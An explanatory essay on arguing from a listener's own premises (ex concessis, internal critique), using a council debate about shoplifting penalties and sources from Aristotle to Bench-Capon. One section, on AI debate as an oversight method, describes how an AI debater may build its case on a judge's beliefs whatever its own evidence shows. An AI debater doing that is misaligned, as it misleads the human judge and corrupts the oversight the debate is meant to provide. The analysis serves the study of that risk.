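# Arguing from the Listener's Own Premises: When It Is Sound Persuasion and Whether a Debate Judge Can Tell

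## What it means to argue from a listener's own premises

An argument ex concessis (Latin for "from things granted") takes its premises from what the listener has conceded or already accepts, whether or not the speaker accepts them. For example, an atheist who wants a parish to house refugees might quote the Gospels to its members. A union negotiator might base her case on the company's own profit forecast, which she privately thinks is too optimistic. Both start from premises the listener will not dispute, so they can go straight to what follows from those premises.

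The same method, when used against a position or theory, is called internal critique. The critic uses only the position's own claims and standards. For example, someone can show that a tax plan would miss its own revenue target without offering a rival theory of taxation. In both uses, the listener's premise is the claim that the listener accepts and the speaker reasons from.

A speaker who argues from the listener's premises instead of their own beliefs may think a premise is false. If the argument works, the listener has reached a conclusion by relying on a claim that the speaker, if asked directly, would have told her to drop. Whether that is fair, and whether an observer could distinguish it from ordinary honest argument, depends on details that are easier to see in an example.

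### Ruth, Amir and the shoplifters

Ruth sits on a council that must decide whether supervised work orders should replace short jail terms for shoplifting. She holds two views that bear on the decision:

- D: offenders should get what they deserve.
- T: harsher penalties deter shoplifting.

D is a value, and T is a claim of fact that evidence could in principle settle. Amir rejects both. He does not think desert is a good reason to punish anyone, and he thinks shoplifters give little thought to how heavy the penalty is. He favours work orders because people serving them keep their jobs and homes. Ruth has heard that reason, and it did not persuade her.

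Amir can instead argue from D that a person who takes goods owes something back, that supervised work makes them give it, and that a week in a cell repays nobody, so the work order fits the offence better. From T he can argue that sixty hours of supervised work, spread over two months of weekends, is harsher than a week in jail and will therefore deter more. Both arguments are ex concessis. The argument from T becomes an internal critique when Amir uses it against Ruth's support for jail. If she backs jail because harsh penalties deter, then by her own standard she has picked the weaker penalty.

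Each argument also needs a second premise that Ruth has not conceded. She has never said that supervised work counts as repayment, or that sixty hours of it is worse than a week in jail. Amir has to persuade her to accept these premises or assert and defend them himself. Few real arguments take every premise from the listener, and the speaker has to defend the others as he would in any argument.

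### From Aristotle to Locke

Aristotle described this form of argument in *On Sophistical Refutations*, where he sorted arguments in dialogue into four classes by where their premises come from. Didactic arguments start from the principles of the subject, which the learner takes on trust. Dialectical arguments start from generally accepted opinions and work towards the contradictory of a thesis. Contentious arguments start from opinions that only seem to be generally accepted, or only seem to reach their conclusion. Examination-arguments start from premises that the answerer accepts and that anyone who claims to know the subject must know. *The Aristotelian elenchus* uses the Greek-derived name "peirastic" for this last class.

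An argument ex concessis requires only that the listener accept the premise. Aristotle's examiner must also use a premise that a person with knowledge of the subject would know. Read strictly, this added condition excludes false premises, since nobody can know a falsehood. If Amir is right about deterrence, T is false, so his argument from T would fail as an examination-argument even though Ruth accepts T wholeheartedly.

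An early form of internal critique appears in the same work. According to *Aristotle’s Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle understood a genuine refutation as a deduction from the other person's opinions to a conclusion that contradicts another position that person holds.

The later name for this kind of argument, "argumentum ad hominem", causes confusion today. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces it to a passage in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* that separates absolute proof from "proof relative to this person". In a thirteenth-century commentary on that passage, Thomas Aquinas called the relative kind *demonstratio ad hominem*. By the seventeenth century, logic textbooks were using "argumentum ad hominem" for reasoning from the other party's concessions, whatever the subject. The term was already in use when John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*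 (1689), listed four sorts of argument that people use to win assent. He described the third as "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He thought that only the fourth, which draws its proofs from the foundations of knowledge or probability, brought "true instruction".

Locke did not condemn the third sort of argument, and he used it freely. Longaker, in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, follows him through a twelve-year pamphlet war with the theologian Jonas Proast, who wanted magistrates to use moderate force to bring people to consider the true, Anglican religion. Proast held that the law of nature obliges magistrates to promote the true religion by force. Locke asked what this law obliged Huaina Capac, emperor of Peru, to do. The emperor had never heard of Christianity, so he could not promote it, but if he did nothing he neglected his duty. Proast had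 therefore described "a duty and no duty at the same time". Locke did not think that magistrates had any such duty, and used Proast's premise only to show where it led.

The term "ad hominem" once referred to reasoning from an opponent's own claims. Since the late nineteenth century, logic textbooks have mostly used it for attacks on a speaker's character or motives, so argumentation theorists now tend to call the older form ex concessis. Hitchcock writes that this older form is an argument *to* the opponent, addressed to commitments the opponent has already made, and that it is legitimate even when the speaker does not share them, as long as the speaker does not claim to have proved the conclusion to everyone. The logician Richard Whately set down this limit in 1826.

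### Commitment and belief

Saying that Ruth "holds" T could mean that she privately believes it or that she has stated it publicly, for example by telling a council meeting last spring that soft penalties invite theft. In the second sense, T is a commitment, which is a claim that a person has asserted or conceded, or is bound to by what they have asserted.

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin built a theory of argument on commitment rather than belief. *A dialogue model of belief* recounts that "believed" seemed to him too psychological a word because it calls up pictures of mental states. He proposed that each party to a discussion has a "commitment-store", a running record of what that party has accepted so far. A speaker who has to stay consistent must be able to add each new statement to the store without contradiction. The store works roughly as a set of the speaker's beliefs would,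 but it "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

A person can be committed to a claim without believing it. A suspect who confesses to a killing on a police videotape has committed himself to having done it, and the tape is evidence of that commitment even if he made the story up. An investor may accept a stockbroker's forecast of enormous gains while believing, deep down, that only the broker ever wins. People also grant a point for the sake of argument without believing it, or without being able to know whether it is true.

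An argument ex concessis can start from what the listener has said or from what she believes. If Ruth said T in public to please her voters and never believed it, Amir's argument will make it hard for her to disagree at the next meeting without contradicting herself, but it won't change her private opinion of work orders. Formal models of dialogue would still count him as having persuaded her, because they define persuasion as a change in the listener's commitments. *A dialogue model of belief* raises the objection that in real life a listener hasn't been persuaded until she believes the conclusion. Anyone who argues from a listener's premises should therefore decide early whether to hold her to what she has said or to change her mind.

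For the speaker, we need to consider beliefs as well as commitments. A person lies only if he believes that what he asserts is false, and we can't tell whether he does from a record of his public statements alone. What Amir really thinks of T affects what he is doing when he argues from it, even if it doesn't change his wording.

### Four attitudes a speaker can have

Suppose Ruth hears the argument from T: work orders are harsher than a week in jail, harsher penalties deter, so work orders will deter more. Any of four speakers could have said this to her in exactly the same words.

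- Amir believes T. He can assert it in his own voice, and the argument is an ordinary one that happens to begin where Ruth already stands.
- Amir is unsure about T. Perhaps he has read studies that point both ways. He thinks the argument may well be sound, though he would not stake much on it.
- Amir believes T is false. T is then a rejected premise, meaning a listener's premise that the speaker believes false. Galileo, according to Hitchcock, used "ad hominem" for arguments from premises that the opponent accepts and the arguer does not, which takes in this case. Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may argue this way.
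- Amir does not care whether T is true. He has never looked into it and has no plans to. An hour later he will tell a councillor who finds jail cruel that work orders are the mild option, because that is what will work on her.

In the story as told, Amir believes T false, and he rejects D as well. The other three versions are useful for comparison.

A speaker can sincerely support a conclusion without believing the premise he uses to argue for it. Amir wants work orders in all four versions, so if Ruth asks whether he really believes in the policy, he can honestly say yes every time. To find out whether he believes the premise, she would have to ask about T. Whether Amir believes T is also separate from whether T is true. He may be wrong about deterrence, in which case he has led Ruth to a good conclusion through a premise he wrongly thought was bad. Or he may sincerely believe T and still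 mislead her because T is false. His sincerity about T is therefore evidence of how he is treating Ruth, but only weak evidence of whether work orders will reduce shoplifting.

Rejecting the value premise, D, is a little different from rejecting the factual premise, T. If Amir thinks T is false, he thinks Ruth has a fact wrong and that a vote based on it may not get her the drop in shoplifting she wants, because he doesn't think harshness will produce it. If he rejects D, he disagrees with her about what punishment is for. A vote based on D still gives Ruth what she wants if work orders do fit the offence better, even if Amir thinks she is wrong to want it.

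### When the listener is a judge

Arguing from a listener's premises now matters in practice for supervising AI systems. In the oversight method known as debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI judge picks the winner based on the exchange. The debaters usually take turns, and each can attack what the other has written. The method is meant for questions on which the debaters know more than the judge, who could not find the answer alone but may be able to follow an objection once a debater raises it. Ruth could use such a debate for her own decision, with one system arguing for work orders and the other for jail. Each would be trying to win her verdict, so a debater that had learned she holds T would have a reason to build its case on T, whether or not its own information supported T.

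Aristotle's answerer and Locke's Proast were opponents who could reply. According to Hitchcock, an opponent faced with an argument from his own concessions can accept the conclusion, take back a concession or challenge the inference. When Ruth talks with Amir in person, she can do any of these. She can say that he has a point, that she is less sure of T than she thought if it leads there, or that a week in jail is far worse than two months of lost weekends, and ask him how he concluded the opposite.

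Formal dialogue games have rules for these replies. *A dialogue model of belief* describes one called CB, which Walton published in 1984. Players have four kinds of move: stating something, withdrawing a statement, asking whether something is true, and demanding a reason for it. A statement goes into the player's commitment-store, and a withdrawal takes it out. When one player shows that a claim follows immediately from the other's commitments, the claim joins the other's store, and the other player may not withdraw it while still committed to the premises behind it. The first player to show that his own thesis follows from the other's commitments wins. Winning at CB therefore means arguing ex concessis, and the rules don't require either player to believe what is said. A player can protect himself by withdrawing a premise before the other side has used it.

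A judge usually has no such move, because she listens or reads and then delivers a verdict. If Ruth begins to doubt T halfway through a debate, neither debater finds out. If they have misread her, and she meant only that harsher penalties deter repeat offenders, she can't correct them. The rival debater can still object, but doing so may not help it win. If it defends jail as the tougher penalty, it needs T as much as its opponent does, so it may argue about which penalty is harsher instead of challenging T.

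It also matters whose premises a debater uses. Locke argued from Proast's premises in print, where readers could see that the premises were Proast's and watch Proast try to answer. An AI debater can do the same with something its rival said earlier, and the rival can then retract or explain it. When the debater argues from one of the judge's beliefs, the judge both supplies the premise and rules on the argument. She is also the person least likely to notice that the premise needs support, because she already believes it.

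If Amir persuades Ruth in conversation, he changes only her mind, on grounds she already held, but a judge's verdict goes on to bind or inform other people. Once Ruth has voted, the new penalty applies to shoplifters who had no part in the exchange, and the next town may cite her council's decision without knowing that it rested on T or asking whether T is true.

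## Finding out what the listener is committed to

Before Amir can argue from what Ruth accepts, he has to know what she accepts. Aquinas faced a similar problem in *Summa Contra Gentiles* when he defended Christian doctrine against people who did not share it. He could argue from the Old Testament with Jews and from the New Testament with heretics. Muslims and pagans accepted neither, so he argued with them from natural reason, which he thought everyone was bound to accept, though he warned that it often fails on questions about God. He also admitted that he did not know his opponents' words well enough to refute each of them from those words. Earlier Christian writers could do that with pagans because they had been pagans themselves or had lived among them.

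Aquinas's rule sorts listeners by group, which suits a book because its author will never meet its readers. John Rawls gave the name conjecture to reasoning from what one supposes other people's doctrines to be, and this starts from a similar guess. Amir has only one listener, and he can talk to her. He can collect what she has asserted and separate it from what she has only implied and what he is guessing. He can also ask her to confirm her assertions, settle what the key words mean, and check that she has not taken anything back.

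### Collecting what she has said

Hamblin's commitment-store is a running record of a player's commitments. A statement enters it when the player asserts it or, as Hitchcock adds, concedes it in answer to a question. One answer can add more than the player meant to grant. For example, "Have you stopped cheating on your tax returns?" presupposes that the person has cheated. According to Walton (1993) in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, an unqualified yes adds that presupposition to the person's commitments, so the question is fair only if they have already admitted to cheating.

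Amir needs to collect more than the listener's premises. *A dialogue model of belief* sets out Hamblin's four tests for a good argument. The listener must accept the premises, accept the kind of step that leads from them to the conclusion, and be content to leave any missing premise unstated. The fourth test is that she would not accept the conclusion without the argument. Hamblin considered stricter tests that require the premises to be true or known to be true. According to McMaster University's notes on his book *Fallacies*, he found them too strong, because in practice an argument with an accepted premise and an accepted step is good even if the premise is false.

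Amir's list for Ruth starts with her statement to the council last spring that soft penalties invite theft. He should write down her words rather than his summary, T, because T is a stronger claim. Ruth could think that a trivial fine invites theft and still doubt that increasing the penalty beyond a week in jail makes a difference.

Amir should also note whether Ruth asserted a statement or only conceded it. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, defines an assertion as a statement that its speaker must defend if challenged. Someone who only concedes a statement lets the other side use it in an argument but doesn't have to defend it. In one of Krabbe's sample dialogues, Olga grants Peter that the almanac is right about the skating weather, and Peter then asks her why she thinks so. Krabbe counts Peter's question as a subtle straw man, since Olga never undertook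 to prove anything. If Ruth granted T only to hear where Amir's argument was going, he can't later demand her evidence for it.

A casual remark can look like a principle once it is on the list of the listener's commitments. Suppose Ruth said, on the day someone robbed her brother's shop, that thieves should all be locked up. If Amir treats this as her considered view, he will find her inconsistent every time she supports fining a thief. He can recognize the mistake when she rejects the consequences at once and doesn't feel that she has given anything up, or when nothing else she has said or voted for fits the remark. Amir can then ask whether she would say the same about a different case. If she wouldn't, he should cross out the general rule and keep whatever she meant about her brother's shop.

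### Separating it from what she has implied

*Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) divides a person's commitments into a "light side" of explicit commitments and a "dark side" of unstated ones, which other people can only infer and which the person may not know she has. Krabbe counts as explicit only what someone says in the present dialogue. Ruth's speech last spring is therefore evidence of an unstated commitment until she repeats the claim to Amir.

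A listener's conduct is also evidence of their commitments, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. Walton imagines a reporter who condemns politicians for accepting free trips and large speaking fees but who, as a travel writer, has often accepted the same benefits herself. She may be committed to the principle that accepting them is wrong and break it, or she may never have been committed to it. Her travel records can't show which is true, so anyone who wants to argue from the principle still has to ask her.

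Walton also discusses inferring a group's commitments from its general position. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, had proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. Critics objected that real conservatives should oppose government bureaucracy wherever the private sector can provide the service. Defenders answered that they stood for a "progressive conservatism" with room for compassion. Walton thinks the critics had enough to put the burden of proof on the foundation, though it might still reply successfully.

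That seems fair for an organisation that presents itself as conservative, but an individual member of a group has usually committed to much less. If Amir assumes that Ruth holds T because her party campaigns for tough sentences, he is relying on a stereotype. He can catch the mistake by looking for a quotation. If he can quote the party's leaflet but nothing Ruth has said or written, the commitment is the party's. He can ask her whether she shares it, or openly address his argument to the party's position and let her say where she differs.

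### Asking her, and settling the words

Walton's test for an unstated commitment is to ask the other person, "Are you committed to this or not?" In a formal game he published in 1987, if a player says "no commitment" to a statement that is among his unstated commitments (his "dark side"), the statement moves at once to his "light side", where the opponent may use it as a premise. The rule works because the game records each player's unstated commitments. Nobody has such a record for Ruth, so Amir has to rely on her answer. An AI debater that can't question its judge may have only a description of her to rely on.

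The way Amir asks affects how far he can rely on the answer. In Krabbe's example, Peter presses Olga to admit that she trusts the almanac, which he himself may accept only for the sake of argument. He tells her, "You always said you trusted the almanac completely," and adds that she can't deny it. She agrees. Krabbe treats this as an honest admission, but a real person in her place might say yes just to stop the badgering.

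Ruth's answer also depends on when Amir asks. If he asks her about deterrence before she knows what he is arguing for, she has no reason to slant her answer, but she also has little reason to think hard about it. Once she knows his conclusion, she will look for exceptions she had overlooked, and some of them will be genuine. He should ask at both points and argue from whatever she still accepts the second time.

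Amir also has to find out what Ruth means by "harsher". His argument from T treats the work order as the harsher penalty, but Ruth may measure harshness by how much liberty the offender loses. A week in a cell takes 168 hours and the work order takes 60, so by her measure jail is harsher. She could accept "harsher penalties deter" in her sense and "work orders are harsher" in Amir's, but the conclusion wouldn't follow, because "harsher" would mean something different in each premise.

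This is equivocation, which typically shows when the listener agrees to each premise separately but resists the conclusion. Amir can test for it by replacing the ambiguous word with Ruth's definition wherever it occurs. "Penalties that take away more liberty deter more" may still sound right to her, but "sixty hours of work takes away more liberty than a week in a cell" is plainly false. He then has to persuade her to measure harshness differently or give up the argument. D needs the same check, because "what they deserve" could mean that offenders should repay what they took or that they should suffer for taking it, and only the first reading favours work orders.

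### Checking that she still holds it

Hamblin's original game let both players keep withdrawing commitments indefinitely, so neither could count on anything the other had granted. Forbidding withdrawal would be no better, because, as Krabbe points out, every successful discussion ends with a withdrawal. Either the person defending the thesis gives it up or the other person gives up her doubt. Krabbe proposes that the rules for withdrawal depend on the kind of commitment.

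| Kind of commitment | How it arises | Whether Ruth may withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | She states it and must defend it if challenged | Yes, without giving a reason, but the argument it belongs to goes too |
| Free concession | She grants it when asked | Yes, without giving a reason, in a relaxed discussion; a strict one may forbid it |
| Presumption | Both sides take it for granted until evidence tells against it | Yes, but she owes a reason |
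| Principle | Amir brings an unstated commitment into the open and she admits it | Not in the same dialogue |
| Axiom | Both sides agree to keep it fixed throughout | Only by abandoning the dialogue |

Krabbe suggests the ban on withdrawing a principle as one possible rule, and it suits a formal game better than a council decision. If Ruth admits she holds T and then sincerely comes to doubt it, Amir gains nothing by holding her to it unless he only wants to win the exchange.

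When Ruth withdraws an assertion that served as a premise of her own argument, she also gives up the premises she combined with it and any reasons she offered in its support. If she drops T to avoid Amir's conclusion, she therefore loses her deterrence argument for jail. Amir should welcome that, since he thinks T is false. She may prefer to keep T and reject a different premise, such as the claim that work orders are harsher. Krabbe's rules allow either choice, because they require only that someone who rejects a conclusion also reject at least one of the premises that lead to it.

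When the parties disagree about whether a claim follows from what one of them has accepted, Walton and Krabbe's model allows a short, strict dialogue inside the looser one, and neither can withdraw anything until it ends. If Amir won it, Ruth would have to accept the claim. She could withdraw it afterwards only if she also gave up at least one of the concessions he had used to win.

A listener may also change her mind between conversations. Ruth may have granted last year that local thefts were rising, then seen new figures. She might object that she no longer thinks so, or Amir might find a later statement or vote of hers that doesn't fit. He should date each entry and ask again before relying on an old one. If she has dropped the claim, he has to drop whatever he based on it. He should also stop attacking the rest of an argument she has abandoned. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter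 first relies on John's report of what the almanac says, then gives up the almanac and turns to the weather reports. When Olga later asks whether John is trustworthy, Krabbe says her challenge may be a straw man, because Peter's argument no longer depends on John's word.

### Finding out how she ranks her values

Ruth could confirm every premise and still reject the conclusion without contradicting herself, because something else matters more to her. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon gives the example of two people who disagree about raising income tax, one of whom wants more equality while the other wants to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still rank the value it appeals to below their own.

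His model builds on an earlier one by Phan Minh Dung, which contains only a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others. Bench-Capon adds a set of values, the value each argument promotes, and an audience's ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. An attack therefore always succeeds when the two arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

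To find the arguments that survive, one accepts every argument that nothing defeats, removes those that the accepted arguments defeat, and repeats this with the arguments that are left. For a given ranking, this gives exactly one set of surviving arguments, as long as every loop of attacks includes arguments for at least two values.

Suppose Ruth is weighing three arguments:

- R: work orders should replace jail, because a thief owes something back and work makes them repay it. It promotes desert.
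- C: jail should stay, because a person in a cell can't steal from shops. It promotes safety.
- P: a penalty should answer what a person has done, and C would punish people for thefts they have not committed. It promotes desert.

C attacks R, P attacks C, and nothing attacks P. If Ruth ranks desert above safety, C's attack on R fails because she prefers the value behind R. P's attack on C succeeds, so P and R survive, and she should vote for work orders. If she ranks safety above desert, C defeats R and P's attack on C fails, so P and C survive, and she should vote for jail.

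P survives under both rankings because nothing attacks it. In the second case, Ruth can grant that P has merit and still think safety outweighs it. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) gives the underlying rule that a failed attack is deleted, not reversed, so C does not defeat P in return.

Amir therefore has to know both that Ruth holds D and what she would give up for it. The model takes her ranking of values as given. Two values allow two strict rankings and three allow six, all of which *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) works through for one example. Five values would allow 120, but Amir needs to ask only about the pairs of values on which an attack depends.

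Amir will probably learn more by asking Ruth about a specific case than by asking a general question. Walton describes a man who has often lectured his wife on putting family before work. When their daughter falls ill at day care during an important negotiation, he argues that he should stay in the meeting. His commitments to family and work had never clashed before, so neither he nor his wife had seen how he would rank them. Amir could ask Ruth whether she would still want offenders to repay the shops if it meant a dozen more thefts a year.

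If the speaker can't find out how the listener ranks values, he can look for an argument that survives objections under every ranking, which Bench-Capon calls "objectively acceptable". Bench-Capon's main example is Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and, to save his life, takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Once someone objects that Hal has endangered Carla's life, the argument that he must compensate her survives whether the listener puts life or property first. If Carla is instead a pharmacist with no need of insulin, that objection no longer applies, and the argument for compensation survives only for listeners who put property first.

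Amir can try the same thing by adding an argument that promotes safety and attacks C. His argument from T fits, since it concludes that work orders will prevent more thefts. If Ruth accepts that work orders are harsher than jail, this argument defeats C under either ranking, because it and C both promote safety. R then survives whichever value she puts first, so T is very useful to a speaker who doesn't know her ranking.

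Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as value-free, so they can defeat any argument they attack, however the audience ranks its values. Amir's own view is that shoplifters give little thought to how heavy the penalty is, which would be a factual argument against T. If anyone puts it to Ruth and nobody can answer it, the argument from T fails, C is back under consideration, and her vote again depends on whether she ranks desert above safety.

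## Stating what such an argument proves

Suppose that when Amir argues from T, Ruth confirms that she thinks harsher penalties deter shoplifting and agrees that sixty hours of supervised work is harsher than a week in jail. Nobody at the meeting challenges either claim, and Amir concludes that the council should replace short jail terms with work orders (Q). He has proved a conditional conclusion of the form "if you hold P, you must accept Q", where P is whatever premise the speaker takes from the listener, in this case T. He hasn't proved Q itself, because he has given no reason to believe T.

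Here "must" means only that Ruth can't consistently believe T, agree that T leads to Q, and reject Q. Already believing T doesn't oblige her to accept Q, because she can instead give up T or deny that T leads to Q. Amir hopes she will accept Q, but nothing in his argument favours that response over the other two. If Ruth finds Q absurd, she would reason just as well by taking the argument as a reason to doubt T.

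### A conclusion about one person

Whately called the conclusion of such an argument "relative and particular". Finocchiaro's *Valid Ad Hominem Arguments in Philosophy* quotes his definition, in which the speaker establishes that "this man is bound to admit it", given the man's principles or conduct, but not that "such and such is the fact".

In Whately's example, critics call a sportsman barbarous for killing hares and trout for fun, and he asks them why they eat meat. Hitchcock reads the question as moving the burden of proof, so that critics who eat meat now have to explain how killing for food differs from killing for sport. The question doesn't show that hunting for sport is innocent. A vegetarian critic has nothing to explain and can repeat the charge.

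Whately thought such arguments perfectly fair if the speaker makes them openly, and sometimes necessary with people who won't listen to a general argument. He saw a fallacy only where the speaker presents the conclusion as established for everyone. Hitchcock thinks "ad hominem fallacy" is a confusing name for that mistake, since the argument is in order and the speaker has only misdescribed it. He calls the argument itself "merely of limited probative value". Amir may press Ruth with the consequences of T, but the other councillors learn little about work orders from this, and they don't learn whether T is true. Isaac Watts, a hymn-writer who also wrote on logic, said a speaker can argue this way "whether the opinions be true or false".

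### Showing that a position conflicts with itself

Locke ranked this kind of argument below real proof because it doesn't establish that the person making it is right. If Ruth contradicts herself, she has made a mistake, but Amir may be wrong too. Leibniz replied in his *New Essays on Human Understanding* that the argument does show "that one or other assertion is false", so the opponent is mistaken either way.

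Leibniz's reply leaves Q unproved, as Locke had said, but it identifies something the speaker has proved. If P leads to Q, then P and the denial of Q can't both be true, whatever anyone believes about P. A critic makes a negative use of the argument when he wants to show only that a position conflicts with itself, as Locke did when he used Proast's law of nature against him. For this purpose P need not be true, and the critic may even know that it is false.

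The critic still needs a sound link from P to Q. T conflicts with Ruth's support for jail as a deterrent only if work orders are in fact harsher than a week in jail, and Amir supplied that premise. If she stops accepting it, he has shown only that T, his own premise and her support for jail are inconsistent when taken together. The negative use can work without true premises only when they all come from the position under attack.

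Finocchiaro discusses an example from the philosopher George Berkeley. Materialists argued that external bodies probably exist, because our sensations are easiest to explain if they do. Berkeley answered that these materialists admit they can't understand how a body could act on a mind, so by their own account bodies don't explain sensations. Finocchiaro points out that this shows only that the materialists have no explanation in terms of bodies to offer, not that none exists. A later materialist who thought he understood how bodies affect minds could reject the admission, and Berkeley's objection would no longer apply to him.

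Someone who contradicts himself may also learn something about himself. *Argumentation Ab Homine in Philosophy* (Leal, 2021) traces the method to Socrates, who used people's answers to his questions to refute them. Aristotle later treated this kind of argument as a preparation for proof and inferior to it. Leal thinks Aristotle missed the point, because Socrates was examining people's whole lives as well as their beliefs. The general Laches says he knows what courage is but can't express it, which ought to make him wonder what kind of man he is. His failure to express it doesn't tell him what courage is. Similarly, Ruth can discover that she has never thought through her case for jail and still not know which penalty to vote for.

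### Getting the listener to adopt the conclusion

Amir wants more than that, since the council has to choose a penalty. He wants Ruth to adopt Q, which is a positive use of the argument, and a positive use is only as good as P. If T is false, the argument gives her no good reason for Q, although Q may still be true for the reason she rejected earlier, that people on work orders keep their jobs and homes. Whether Amir may use T while believing it false is a separate question.

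Amir could use almost the same words to criticise Ruth's position or to argue for his own. "By your own standard, a week in jail is the weaker penalty" is a criticism of hers. If he adds "So vote for work orders", he is asking her to adopt his, and the criticism alone doesn't justify that. She could answer that the council should lengthen the jail terms, because a month in a cell would be harsher than sixty hours of work. T supports whichever penalty is harshest, so it supports work orders only if the council is choosing between them and short jail terms.

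### Johnstone's claim about philosophy

The American philosopher Henry W. Johnstone Jr. thought philosophy had no stronger kind of argument. In a 1952 article, which Crosswhite (2001) describes as a break with his earlier empiricism, he first argued that all valid philosophical arguments are ad hominem in the older sense, which for him amounted to internal critique. By "valid" he meant that an argument establishes the conclusion it claims to establish, which requires more than correct logical form.

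*Henry Johnstone's Theory of Philosophical Argumentation* (Sułkowska, 2003) explains Johnstone's reasoning by comparing two disputes. If two people disagree about whether methyl alcohol boils at a higher temperature than water, each can imagine the other being right. But an existentialist who holds that authentic existence matters more than technological progress can't see progress as important at all, except where it serves authentic existence. Johnstone thought that anyone who holds a philosophical position similarly takes it to include all the relevant evidence. A critic who brings evidence from outside the position therefore assumes that it is wrong, which is what he has to show. According to the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Houtlosser, Johnstone held that every philosophical argument from the facts of the matter begs the question in this way. The critic can therefore argue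 only from the position's own commitments.

One of Johnstone's examples, as Finocchiaro presents it, concerns Norman Malcolm, who claimed that ordinary language is the only correct language in philosophy. An objector could point out that Plato and Kant did not use words in ordinary ways, but Malcolm would reply that they were using language incorrectly, so the objection would not persuade him. Johnstone looked instead at Malcolm's own use of the phrase "ordinary language". People usually apply it to something like a physicist explaining her work to a reporter without jargon. Malcolm also applied it to the technical talk of physicists among themselves. That is not an ordinary use of the phrase, so by his own standard he had stated his thesis in incorrect language. He could add an exception for statements about ordinary language, but he would then be admitting that the objection was right.

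Aristotle's reply to Eudoxus is another example. Eudoxus had argued that pleasure is the chief good because adding it to any good thing makes that thing more desirable. Aristotle replied that adding wisdom to a pleasant life makes that life more desirable, so the same reasoning would make wisdom the chief good. Sułkowska notes that Aristotle was attacking Eudoxus's reasoning, not his conclusion. The reply leaves open whether pleasure is the chief good.

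Finocchiaro reports that Warren Hockenos objected to Johnstone's thesis in 1968. Hockenos argued that if a critic establishes that a position is inconsistent, the inconsistency is an objective fact, and the argument is no longer merely relative to the person who holds the position. Leibniz's reply to Locke suggests the same conclusion. Johnstone admitted that such criticisms had made him modify his view over the years, but he also answered that a proof of inconsistency works only on someone who shares the critic's idea of inconsistency.

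Finocchiaro's main criticism is that the thesis fits critical arguments but not constructive ones. Philosophers who argue for free will or the immortality of the soul are trying to establish something about the world, and they may have no opponent's position in mind. Johnstone tried to show that constructive arguments are in fact critical. He took John Stuart Mill's argument that happiness is desirable because people desire it, and read it as an attack on Kant. Finocchiaro replies that Mill reasons from his own premises, not Kant's, so the argument isn't ad hominem against Kant. He thinks Johnstone is probably right about philosophical criticism but hasn't shown that the thesis holds for philosophical argument in general.

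Johnstone also brought constructive arguments under his thesis by describing them as arguments that a philosopher addresses to himself, to work out what his own principles commit him to. Amir's positive use of T doesn't fit that description either, because he rejects T and so can't offer himself an argument that starts from it. Besides, T is a factual claim of the sort Johnstone left to science, so Amir and Ruth could look at evidence about deterrence. Johnstone's thesis is more plausible for D. If Amir and Ruth disagree about what punishment is for, there may be no neutral evidence, and an argument from Ruth's own view of desert may be the best Amir can offer her.

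### Putting numbers on the conclusion

So far Ruth has either held T or not held it. In practice she will be more or less sure of it, and simple arithmetic gives the lowest probability that she can then consistently assign to Q. Write Pr for probability, and read "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", so that it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Then:

Pr(Q) ≥ Pr(P) + Pr(if P then Q) − 1

This is because there are three possible cases: T is false, T is true and Q is false, or both are true. If Ruth gives T a probability of 0.9, the first case gets 0.1. If she also gives the conditional 0.9, the second case gets 0.1, since that is the only case where the conditional is false. That leaves 0.8 for the case where both are true, so she must give Q at least 0.8. She can go higher, since Q could be true even if T is false, but not above 0.9, because Q is false in the second case.

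Suppose she hears the argument and still gives Q only 0.3. Her numbers are then inconsistent, and she has to change at least one of them, though the arithmetic doesn't determine which. She can raise Q to 0.8, or she can keep Q at 0.3 and lower either T or the conditional to 0.4 or less. These are the same three responses as before, except that she can now combine them by changing each number a little.

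For Amir, who gives T only 0.1, the same formula has a very different result:

| | Probability of T | Probability of "if T then Q" | Lowest possible for Q | Highest possible for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| A councillor unsure about deterrence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Amir | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Amir's lower bound is 0, so the argument he is making to Ruth gives him no reason to believe or doubt its conclusion, Q. He can still be quite confident that work orders are the better policy, but his confidence has to come from something else, such as what he knows about jobs and homes.

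Amir's 0.9 for the conditional is less impressive than it looks, because on this reading "if T then Q" is true whenever T is false. Anyone who gives T only 0.1 therefore has to give the conditional at least 0.9, whatever they think about work orders. If Amir instead estimates how likely Q would be if T were true, and his answer is 0.9, the conditional rises to 0.99 and his lower bound for Q rises to 0.09. Ruth's lower bound would be 0.81 by the same method. The change makes little difference to either of them, because nearly all of the gap between them comes from the different probabilities they give T.

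Doubts also add up as an argument gets longer. Ruth's 0.9 for the conditional has to cover any doubt that work orders are harsher or that deterrence should decide the vote. If she gave 0.9 to T and to each of those two claims, and had no doubt that Q follows from all three, her lower bound for Q would be 0.7. Whately warned that people forget this when they follow a long argument. He imagined an author who hears true reports four times in seven and passes on what he hears faithfully two times in three. Each premise is more likely than not, but multiplying their probabilities gives 8/21, well under half.

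### Leaving out the condition

The typical error is to report a conditional conclusion as an unconditional one. According to Hitchcock, the logicians Parry and Hacker call this "illicit metabasis", which means arguing from one person's concessions and then claiming to have proved the conclusion to others. Hitchcock allows that the mistake may be too rare, or too easy to spot, to belong on a list of fallacies. That seems reasonable when everyone in the conversation knows whose premise the speaker is using.

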